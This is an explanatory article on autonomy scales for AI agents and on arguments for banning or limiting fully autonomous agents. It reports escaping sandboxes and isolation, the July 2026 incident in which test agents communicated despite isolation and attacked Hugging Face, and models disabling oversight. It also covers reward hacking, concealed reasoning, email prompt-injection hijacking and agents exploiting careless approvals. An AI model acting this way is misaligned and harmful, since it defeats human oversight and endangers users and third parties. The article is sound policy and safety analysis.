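# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: the 2025 scales and the case against full autonomy

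## Where autonomy scales come from

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Its autonomy is how far it operates without its user's involvement. Engineers have graded machines by their autonomy since the 1970s, and in 2025 two groups of researchers published scales for AI agents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, an AI company, published a control scale, which grades an agent by how much of the program the model controls. Feng, McDonald and Zhang published a user-role scale, which grades an agent by what the user still does.

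When an airline cancels a flight, the traveler might ask an agent to find another one. The agent could only list the flights that still have seats. It could pick one, fill in the passenger details and wait for approval before paying. Or it could pay and send the traveler the new ticket with a short note. The software and its abilities might be identical in all three cases. An autonomy scale ranks such cases by how much the agent does before a person steps in, from full human control to none.

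Other writers use both terms more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that only lists flights arguably meets Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, but an agent with the capacity to buy a ticket unaided may still be required to ask first. They also cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

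### From undersea arms to four kinds of function

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. Divers were close to the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. The problem was how to split a task between a human operator and a computer. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator could drive the arm through every turn, or record the movement once, let the computer repeat it until the nut came free, and then take back control.

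Sheridan and Verplank laid out ten levels for such arrangements. Their original table ran to three pages, and most people know it in the condensed form that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
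| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

At level 5, in the 2000 wording, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". An agent works at this level for a given action when it shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow that specific action before the agent takes it. Level 6 "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is a much weaker check because the action goes ahead if the human doesn't respond. For example, an agent could buy a ticket for a traveler who sleeps through the time allowed for a veto.

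The levels in the table describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who comes up with the options, levels 5 and 6 concern who authorizes the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears afterward. The numbers therefore give only an order, so readers can't assume that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9, or even the same kind of step.

The ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before a choice. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function gets its own level, so a system has four levels instead of one. The flight agent might search for seats with no supervision, rank them by price and arrival time, propose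 one flight, and leave the payment to the traveler. The paper's own example is a missile defense system with high automation in the first three functions and low automation in the last, so that a person keeps control of the firing.

The model was also a design procedure. For each function, the designer first considers how a given level would affect people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their tendency to stop checking, and the skills they lose through disuse. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Designers who follow this procedure usually automate information gathering and analysis heavily, provided that the automation is reliable, and automate decisions less where mistakes would be serious. People who have stopped making a decision are badly placed to take it over when the machine fails. The three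 researchers also allowed the levels to shift during operation as circumstances changed, which many later users of the scale forgot.

### Driving levels in practice and in law

Autonomy levels have had their widest public use in cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the revised edition of J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the software handles steering, speed or both while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the person must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within a limited domain, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 system does so without those limits.

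In J3016, the level applies to whichever feature is engaged. A single car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 motorway system, and its level changes when the driver switches between them. The standard also defines levels by role, meaning what the person, the automation and the rest of the vehicle are each supposed to do, whether or not they do it. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Similarly, a user who clicks through every approval prompt from an agent without reading it has the same official role as one who reads them all.

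Regulators adopted the levels quickly. In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation issued guidance that made manufacturers responsible for grading their own systems by SAE's definitions, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The federal road safety agency would review the grades and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since written the levels into binding regulations, which define an "autonomous vehicle" as one that can meet J3016's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, or that its makers designed with that goal. The regulations cite the April 2021 edition by date, so a later change to the standard does not automatically change the law. Like SAE, they define each automated driving feature by the specific level at which it operates. Inside Global Tech reported that the department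 finalized these rules on April 28, 2026, in a package that tightened permit and safety reporting requirements for all makers of autonomous vehicles.

In China, a car's level of automation is starting to determine who is liable when something goes wrong. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that regulators announced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in August 2026. From July 2027, a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver ignores a request to do so, the car must carry out a preset maneuver that brings it to the safest state it can reach. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes a companion proposal that would make the automaker liable for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active. According to China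 Daily, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 assistance, one level lower, which leaves the driver in charge.

This is the best case for autonomy scales, but it depends on having a single, well-defined task, which agents lack. J3016 covers only driving on a road, which engineers have broken down in detail, and the line between Levels 2 and 3 tracks whether the person or the system was driving, which any court would ask about a crash. An agent may rebook a flight and then edit a company's database. There is no agreed list of what its task includes, and no single moment when a person takes back control.

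### One system, several levels at once

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, objected to such scales well before anyone applied them to AI agents. A system performs many functions, and its level of autonomy can differ between functions and change from moment to moment. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is the bluntest official statement of this objection. In it, a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense told the department to abandon levels of autonomy.

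The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". An unmanned aircraft might follow its waypoints without help while a person interprets the pictures it sends back, and the split may change again for landing. Such a system is "in more than one discrete level simultaneously". Likewise, the flight agent searches at level 7 or higher on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, because nobody approves each query, but pays at level 5. Someone who has to give it a single number could use its highest level, its lowest, or the level of its riskiest action, and the choice would decide which rules apply to it.

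The Defense Science Board did not blame Sheridan for this. The task force said his taxonomy described the state of interaction at a given time, and that later readers had mistaken it for a ladder of increasing difficulty that a whole vehicle climbs. Program managers then based development roadmaps on the levels. They paid for the computer functions that the next level seemed to require, instead of asking which mix of human and machine would do the job. The task force linked this habit to brittle designs that needed extra people to cover the gaps. As broader evidence of poor planning, it cited drone operations that were designed for 20 orbits (continuous patrols) but faced demand for 85, with as many as 170 people supporting a single patrol. Demand on this scale would have strained staffing under any scheme, so the example is weak evidence against levels in particular.

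The task force wanted designers to explicitly assign each mental function to a person or a computer instead of using levels. Designers would then examine these assignments for each kind of user, from vehicle operator to mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. They would also have to state the trade-offs, such as between optimal performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises.

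The task force wanted the military to use more autonomy, and thought that talk of levels fed a fear of machines out of control. It answered that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is, because people supervise every system to some degree and designers build limits into the software. This is a reasonable description of a 2012 drone, but it is less convincing for an agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints, which is what Mitchell and colleagues mean by full autonomy.

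Most of the objection does not apply to J3016, which assigns a level to a feature while that feature is engaged. Much of it does not apply to the 2000 model either, because that model has four separate levels that can change during operation. The objection is decisive against rating a whole product with one number, especially when managers treat the number as a target. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that levels give useful input to the design of highly automated systems at all. They ask why design guidance still relies on "a model of questionable predictive value". If they are right, a designer cannot use even a careful profile of levels to predict how well a person will perform alongside the machine. That matters less to a lawmaker, who can use a level to assign duties without using it to make predictions.

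### Scales for AI models

The scales that appeared shortly before 2025 moved the idea from vehicles to AI models, and tied it to how capable those models were becoming. The main one is in *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper grades AI systems by performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether their skills are narrow or general. It then adds a separate scale for autonomy, with six levels that name the part the AI plays:

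- At level 0 there is no AI.
- At level 1 the AI is a tool: the person controls the task and hands over minor chores.
- At level 2 it is a consultant, which does substantial work but only when a person calls on it.
- At level 3 it is a collaborator, on an equal footing with the person.
- At level 4 it is an expert, which leads while the person gives guidance or handles parts of the job.
- At level 5 it is an agent, and fully autonomous.

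Morris and colleagues usefully separated the scale of autonomy from the scale of capability. They argued that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't necessarily make them the right choice, so people may sensibly use a very capable system as just a tool. They also linked different levels to different risks, such as misplaced trust when the AI is a consultant, or misaligned goals and concentrated power when it is a full agent. By contrast, the five stages that OpenAI shared with its staff in 2024, according to Bloomberg, ranked systems only by ability and not by how closely people supervised them. The stages ran from chatbots through reasoners and agents to systems able to do the work of an organization.

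In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) place *Levels of AGI* in a line of work that starts with Sheridan and Verplank, and adopt the user-role scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang for their own method. Morris and colleagues name the levels in *Levels of AGI* after the AI's role, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang name theirs after the user's. Two names appear in both scales, so each describes the AI in one scale and the user in the other.

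The two scales use "consultant" for opposite parties. At level 2 of *Levels of AGI*, the AI is the consultant and a person runs the task. At L3 of the user-role scale, the agent runs the task and the user is the consultant, whom the agent consults "for expertise and preferences", as Liu and colleagues put it. With the canceled flight, a consultant in Morris's sense suggests some flights when the traveler asks for them. At L3 of the user-role scale, the agent is already rebooking the trip and asks the traveler whether a long layover would be acceptable. "Collaborator" is less confusing because it can describe both the AI and the user, but it is level 3 in *Levels of AGI* and L2 in the user-role scale.

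## Mitchell and colleagues: why fully autonomous agents should not be built

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade an agent by how far the model, rather than the developer, determines which step of the agent's code runs next. At the lowest level, the developer sets the order in advance. At the highest level, the model writes the code itself, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build such agents.

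### Five levels of control over the program

| Level | What the model controls | The example code, in words | What people still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the order of steps | Print the model's output | Everything |
| Router | When each prepared path runs | If the model decides so, take path A; otherwise take path B | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Run the tool the model picks, with the inputs it picks | Which functions run |
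| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to go on | While the program should continue, carry out the next step | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything | Create code from the user's request, then run it | Nothing |

For the canceled flight, a simple processor might reword the airline's notice in plain language. A router would read the traveler's reply and open either the refund form or the rebooking form. At the tool-call level, the model would choose the seat-search tool and fill in the airports and dates. A multi-step agent would keep searching, comparing and holding seats until it judged the job finished. If a fully autonomous agent had no tool for a small regional airline, it could write and run a script to book through the airline's website.

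Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent as software that can make "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning plans that fit the situation in settings where the same action can have different results. The lowest level of their scale, the simple processor, makes no plans, so it hardly qualifies as an agent. The line between tool calls and multi-step agents is also blurry. At the tool-call level, people are supposed to control which functions run, but in the example code the model picks the tool. A clearer difference is that a multi-step agent runs in a loop, and the model's output determines when the loop ends.

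The scale also leaves out approval. Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels mean less input from the user and less code from the developer, but one can decrease without the other. An agent that writes its own code and shows an approval prompt before every run gets the same grade as one that runs its code without approval. Their table has a single "human" for both user and developer. The group had been more specific in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (January 2025). In that version, the developer holds whatever control the model lacks and still defines the system's "high-level functions" at the top level, whereas in the paper only the system has control at that level.

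### Fourteen values and how autonomy affects them

To find out what is at stake at each level, Mitchell and colleagues searched research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles for statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they may cause. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on 14 values for which the material described benefits, risks or both: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. Then they reasoned about how rising autonomy affects each value.

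Mitchell and colleagues gave each value one or more of three marks. An inherent risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy, as when a language model states something false. An amplified risk grows with autonomy. A two-sided value brings more risk and more opportunity as autonomy grows. Accuracy, for example, is both inherent and amplified. A false statement from a simple processor is easy to correct, but a multi-step agent may take ten further steps that rely on it. In the main text, nine of the 14 values have the amplified mark and the other five are two-sided.

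Safety risks worry the group most because they include loss of life. Agents could make people safer by defusing bombs or working in hazardous factories. However, harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence that nobody foresaw. An agent that operates a computer through the same screen as its user can also delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm, because its actions look like the user's. Mitchell and colleagues mark safety as amplified because, they argue, people write guardrails for the situations they can foresee, while a more autonomous agent can keep creating processes that get around those guardrails.

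Security is their best reason for treating the top level differently from the rest. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can limit the damage from an attack, for instance by blocking communication with third parties. At the top level, the agent can write and run new code, which can open breaches the developers never considered. Lower-level agents are still vulnerable. An outsider could hijack a multi-step agent with access to the user's inbox by planting instructions in an email, and the agent could then leak confidential information using only the tools its developer gave it.

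Greater autonomy can raise or lower efficiency. An agent can finish more kinds of task as its level rises, but its mistakes can cascade through many steps, and people may then spend longer finding and fixing them than they saved. Mitchell and colleagues say the balance depends on how accurate the system is and how much control the developer and user have. A level of autonomy that wasted a user's time in early 2025 might therefore save time with a more accurate model, even if the program around it stays the same.

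The marks are judgments, and the group did not apply them consistently. Equity is two-sided and humanlikeness only a growing risk in the main text, but the appendix reverses them. The inconsistency matters little for safety and security, which are marked the same way in both places. But the count of nine amplified risks and five two-sided values reflects how the researchers sorted the literature and cannot show how much harm to expect.

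### The argument for a ban

The case against full autonomy rests on three premises:

1. Risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent.
2. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code can override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against the harms.

Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that risk grows with autonomy on a qualitative review. They did not count accidents at each level or compare agents that differed only in their autonomy. Part of the claim hardly needs data, since an agent that takes more steps between checks has more chances to go wrong unnoticed. But whether the total risk rises also depends on what a person would have done instead, and people make mistakes too. The group lists among the possible benefits of agents that they are not affected by hunger, mood or tiredness.

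Mitchell and colleagues use a nuclear false alarm in 1980 as their historical example. Computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Those computers could raise an alarm but could not launch anything or write their own code. The episode is therefore a good argument for a human check before an irreversible act, but a weaker one for a limit based on who controls the program.

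Even if risk rises at every level, that doesn't show where developers should stop. A router is riskier than a simple processor, but nobody wants to ban routers. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, which they think offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and the kind of human involvement. Yet their appendix describes the interaction risks of multi-step agents, one level below full autonomy, as "impossible to predict or prevent". Taken literally, that would be a reason not to build multi-step agents either.

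The claim about overriding human control does apply specifically to the top level, but whether an agent can override it depends on where its code runs. Developers can run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts it can reach. They then give up control over each function but keep control over the environment. A fixed list of tools does not tightly limit a multi-step agent if one of them is a command line with full access to the computer. The danger depends at least as much on what an agent's actions can reach as on who wrote the code.

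### Two definitions of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues define the top level in two ways. In their table, a model at this level "creates & executes new code". In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The January blog post has a similar qualification, that the code goes beyond the options the developer controls.

Hugging Face's *smolagents*, a library for building agents, includes CodeAgent, which writes its actions as code and can run them in a sandbox. CodeAgent fits the table's definition of a fully autonomous agent, but it doesn't fit the definition in the text if the sandbox contains it. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell said that ethical thinking influenced the library's sandbox approach and that the project explains how to avoid ceding human oversight. The text's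 narrower definition is therefore the fairer reading of the ban. In the same conversation, she called Manus, an agent from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, an example of what had worried her because its makers promoted it as fully autonomous, though a company can use that label whatever limits its agent runs under.

The narrower definition has its own problem, because it doesn't specify whether the constraints must work or only exist. A sandbox with an undiscovered flaw is nominally a constraint, but an agent that finds the flaw can escape.

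This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests under reduced safeguards. They got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at July 7 to 13, and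 did not check OpenAI's report.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can override limits that people set. It also exposes a gap in the ban. OpenAI had set out to test agents inside constraints, so a developer committed to never building a fully autonomous agent could have run the same tests. Mitchell and colleagues also call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and cannot override them, which fits the case better. The incident does not show that risk rises from level to level, because nobody ran less autonomous agents on the same tests. Nor does it show how often agents with full safeguards would do such things, or whether full autonomy has benefits. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* sensibly concludes that AI labs are responsible for what their models do, and that the models are not fully under their makers' control.

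### Does full autonomy have no benefit?

Mitchell and colleagues weigh the harms of full autonomy against its benefits, so their conclusion depends on the benefits being absent or small. Without the premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit, they would have shown only that it is dangerous, which is also true of many things that people build and regulate. They could have argued instead that some harms are too severe for any benefit to justify the risk, but they mention loss of life without making that argument.

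The paper's claim that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit is hard to accept as written, because its own appendix lists several, including complete automation of complex processes, full awareness of context, and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. Mitchell and colleagues may mean that no benefit clearly outweighs the risks, but then their premise depends on a comparison of benefits and risks that the paper does not make.

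Whether the premise is plausible depends on how full autonomy is defined. If the definition covers every agent that writes and runs code, the premise is false, since programmers already use such agents routinely. On the narrower definition, for most tasks there may well be very little that an agent could achieve outside its constraints but not inside well-chosen ones. The premise is harder to judge when waiting for a person has serious drawbacks, or when nobody knows in advance which tools a task will need. Mitchell and colleagues do not work through such cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the argument for a ban but makes a limited case for agents at the top of its own scale.

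Mitchell and colleagues consider whether autonomy might be valuable for its own sake in machines, as people often think it is in their own lives. They reply that philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons for acting, and that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. They therefore see no common philosophical basis for counting an agent's independence as a benefit that offsets the risk.

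Mitchell and colleagues also answer two opposing views. One is that "AI agent" needs no gradations, and they note that scholars and marketers generally don't use any. They reply that this has caused confusion over what counts as an agent, and that levels let people single out full autonomy as the problem. This is a fair reply to someone who uses no levels, but it does not address the Defense Science Board's 2012 objection that one system can be at several levels at once.

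The other opposing view is that people should build fully autonomous agents. Its supporters argue that such agents would help us understand human intelligence and could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Some also hold that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous, and expect it to help with climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues respond that if anyone develops such a system, "humans should always maintain some level of control". They do not explain why this limit would be justified if general intelligence does require full autonomy and the limit therefore meant giving up these benefits. Their premise that full autonomy brings no benefit would be much stronger if the same benefits were available without it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the benefits require full autonomy, which neither side has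 established.

### Banning self-chosen goals, or capping unsupervised steps

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define full autonomy differently. The researchers, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, use a three-level scale from 1990. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They call a level 3 system fully autonomous if it lacks "responsible human oversight". Mitchell and colleagues consider an agent fully autonomous if it writes unlimited code to carry out a user's request, but Adewumi and colleagues do not unless it can also develop its own objectives.

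Mitchell and colleagues offer 12 arguments. Several are about systems that pursue the wrong goals, including threats to human survival, "reward hacking" (scoring well in training by unintended means), and written reasoning that hides a model's real thought process. They cite tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Other arguments, such as those about bias and job losses, apply to AI that nobody would call fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a rise in media-reported AI incidents, from under 100 to more than 600, after the release of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because far more people were using AI by then and far more journalists were writing about it.

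Mitchell and colleagues also rebut six counterarguments. One is that humans are a bottleneck on progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their autonomy. Another draws on Kant: a truly autonomous agent acts on universal moral principles, so it must be ethical. They answer that humans are autonomous and still wage wars. Others point to laws and company safety frameworks, which Mitchell and colleagues welcome, but they say these offer no guarantee.

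Their definition partly assumes their conclusion, which weakens their position. Few people would defend AI without *responsible* oversight, and Adewumi and colleagues let developers and other stakeholders decide what that means in each case. They also write that autonomous weapons at level 2 would be an existential threat without such oversight, which suggests that the oversight matters more than the level of autonomy.

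Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision, which a regulator could measure. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Existing rules, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, often treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. This misses agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning after training. Safety researchers often try to identify dangerous states of the world instead, but nobody can fully observe the world in which an agent acts. A developer, however, knows which actions an agent can take and can count them.

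In its simplest form, the rule extends the limit one action at a time. If the current limit is T − 1 actions, and there is enough evidence that every sequence up to that length carries very low risk, whatever the starting situation, the regulator may treat sequences of T actions as low-risk and allow them. For example, if agents have a long clean record at 49 actions, they may take 50 before a person has to step in. Going to 51 requires new evidence that 50 is very low-risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent would track its own actions and shut down at the limit, and developers who broke the rules would face penalties.

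Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but unlike Mitchell and colleagues' ban, it allows the limit to rise with evidence. The rule also covers agents that write code, because each permitted action must be safe on its own in normal conditions. An agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check is "not yet fit for deployment". An agent that could run any code would probably fail this test, which comes before any counting.

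The hard part is deciding what counts as one action. A script can perform thousands of operations, so a limit of 50 actions does little to restrict an agent if running a script counts as one. Osogami suggests counting only actions with a real effect outside the agent, but doesn't settle which ones those are. Even if agents have a clean record at 49 steps, the sequences they happened to take may not include a rare disaster. For agents that work together, the rule would limit their combined actions, but Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. The 2026 incident, in which separate agents found one another during tests, makes that a serious gap. The limit also depends on human review, because an agent can go on indefinitely if the person who steps in at the limit keeps approving another 50 actions without looking at the previous 50.

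## Feng, McDonald and Zhang: five levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base their levels on the user's role, whereas Osogami would count an agent's actions, and Mitchell and colleagues look at which parts of the program the model controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". The word "designed" reflects their main claim, that developers can choose how much an agent does alone even after they have settled on its model, tools and environment. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

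### Autonomy, capability and agency

Most tests of autonomy don't make this separation. Lassiter and Bent note that these tests rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs a fixed set of tasks. But people often give agents less freedom than the agents' abilities would allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a more capable model can finish the same work sooner, but the result fits the claim that autonomy depends on people's choices as well as on ability.

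Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's agency depends partly on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers can therefore restrain an agent by removing tools or by making it ask its user for feedback.

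Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that developers can't set the two independently in practice. When an agent works with less supervision, people catch fewer of its errors, so it needs a narrower set of tools to stay reliable. They add five levels of agency, which run from reasoning about supplied text to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They treat reversibility as part of agency because a user's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to reverse. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues, because a developer who can adjust two settings separately may still have good reason to choose them together.

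### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one user request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent has the same model and tools at each level.

At L1 the user is the operator and does the planning. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions once the user starts working on the data. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. The weak point is judgment calls, such as which data source to trust. The user is supposed to make these decisions, but the agent can leave them to the user only if it recognizes them as decisions.

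At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides the work between them. In the example, the agent reads and summarizes the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over at any point, for instance if the agent keeps repeating the same searches or cites papers that don't exist. Delegating well takes practice because a new user doesn't know what the agent is bad at. The agent may also be busy with a long task when the user wants it.

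At L3, the agent does the planning and most of the work, with the user as its consultant. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take over. In the example, the user doesn't want any data analysis until they have reviewed the research questions, so the agent drops the analysis from its plan. How well this works depends on when the agent asks for input and whether it asks about things the user knows. A late change can force the agent to redo many other steps.

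The user of an L4 agent is an approver, who can specify beforehand which actions need approval. Otherwise the agent contacts the user only about consequential actions and obstacles it can't get past, such as a missing password. It shows its plan only for information. An L3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, whereas an L4 agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed one and asks for a yes or no. Users may start approving without reading, and a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with the user's) could exploit this to get risky actions approved. The agent may also fail to recognize that an action is consequential, and then nobody reviews it. An agent that stores the user's passwords is also a more attractive target for attackers.

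At L5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report with data analysis and charts, and when something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't correct anything. A badly chosen dataset could spoil the whole report, and the user could only shut the agent down. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also graded some existing products as of June 2025, and put Manus, the agent that had worried Mitchell, at L4 rather than L5.

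The role names can be confusing because a user who approves every action is an operator, at L1, while the "approver" at L4 sees only the actions that seem important. The scale has no obvious place for an agent that makes all the plans, as at L4, but needs approval for every action, as at L1.

A low level doesn't guarantee human oversight either, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. An L1 agent directed by an L5 agent may do all its work without human review. Even when the user is a person, someone else may have set the agent's level. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes this point about workplaces, where the worker who uses an agent is not always the one who chose its autonomy or the one accountable for the consequences.

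### The case for L5

Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow for two exceptions. Developers might be justified in building one for a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world. They might also be justified when the user's involvement makes the result worse, for example because the material is too complex for the user to follow.

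The argument about closed environments depends on those environments staying closed, and the one in OpenAI's July 2026 tests did not. Some evidence supports the argument about harmful involvement. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of decision systems, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than the person and raised it where the AI was not. However, the losses came in decision tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to writing a report, showed gains.

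Studies of multi-step agents mostly support keeping people involved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists several systems in which an agent working with a person did better than the agent alone. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, the model Qwen2.5-VL completed 6.7 percent of one set of tasks on its own and 66.7 percent when a person could take over. Stronger models gain less from help, so these results may not hold for the best current agents. A user seems to improve the outcome mainly when the user is better than the agent at the step in question.

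Even if users' interventions usually make the result of a task worse, that is a weak argument for L5 as Feng and colleagues define it. A developer could build an agent that never asks for help but still lets the user correct it. To justify removing that option, the developer would have to show that users can't tell when to use it. Showing this for a valuable task would provide a counterexample to Mitchell and colleagues' premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but only for full autonomy in the L5 sense, which doesn't require an agent to write code.

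### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that other people can find out which level a developer has chosen and rely on it. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts and tools, and given a particular environment. The process would run as follows:

1. The developer gives a third party a working agent to test in private, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
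2. The third party runs its own tests to check that evidence.
3. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate. If not, it asks the developer for a new version of the agent or the case.
4. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.

The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company, much as Cloudflare issues security certificates for websites. Changes to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need to ask the user. The developer would then have to repeat the process, though minor updates might pass more quickly.

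Certificates could help people combine agents from different developers, because a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions and a team of L5 agents might barely communicate. Certificates could also improve companies' safety frameworks, many of which test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by itself. Feng and colleagues describe an L4 agent that fails to earn money alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval. Its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent that needs no approval. The example is a good criticism of those frameworks, but it also means that a lower level on a certificate doesn't necessarily indicate a safer agent.

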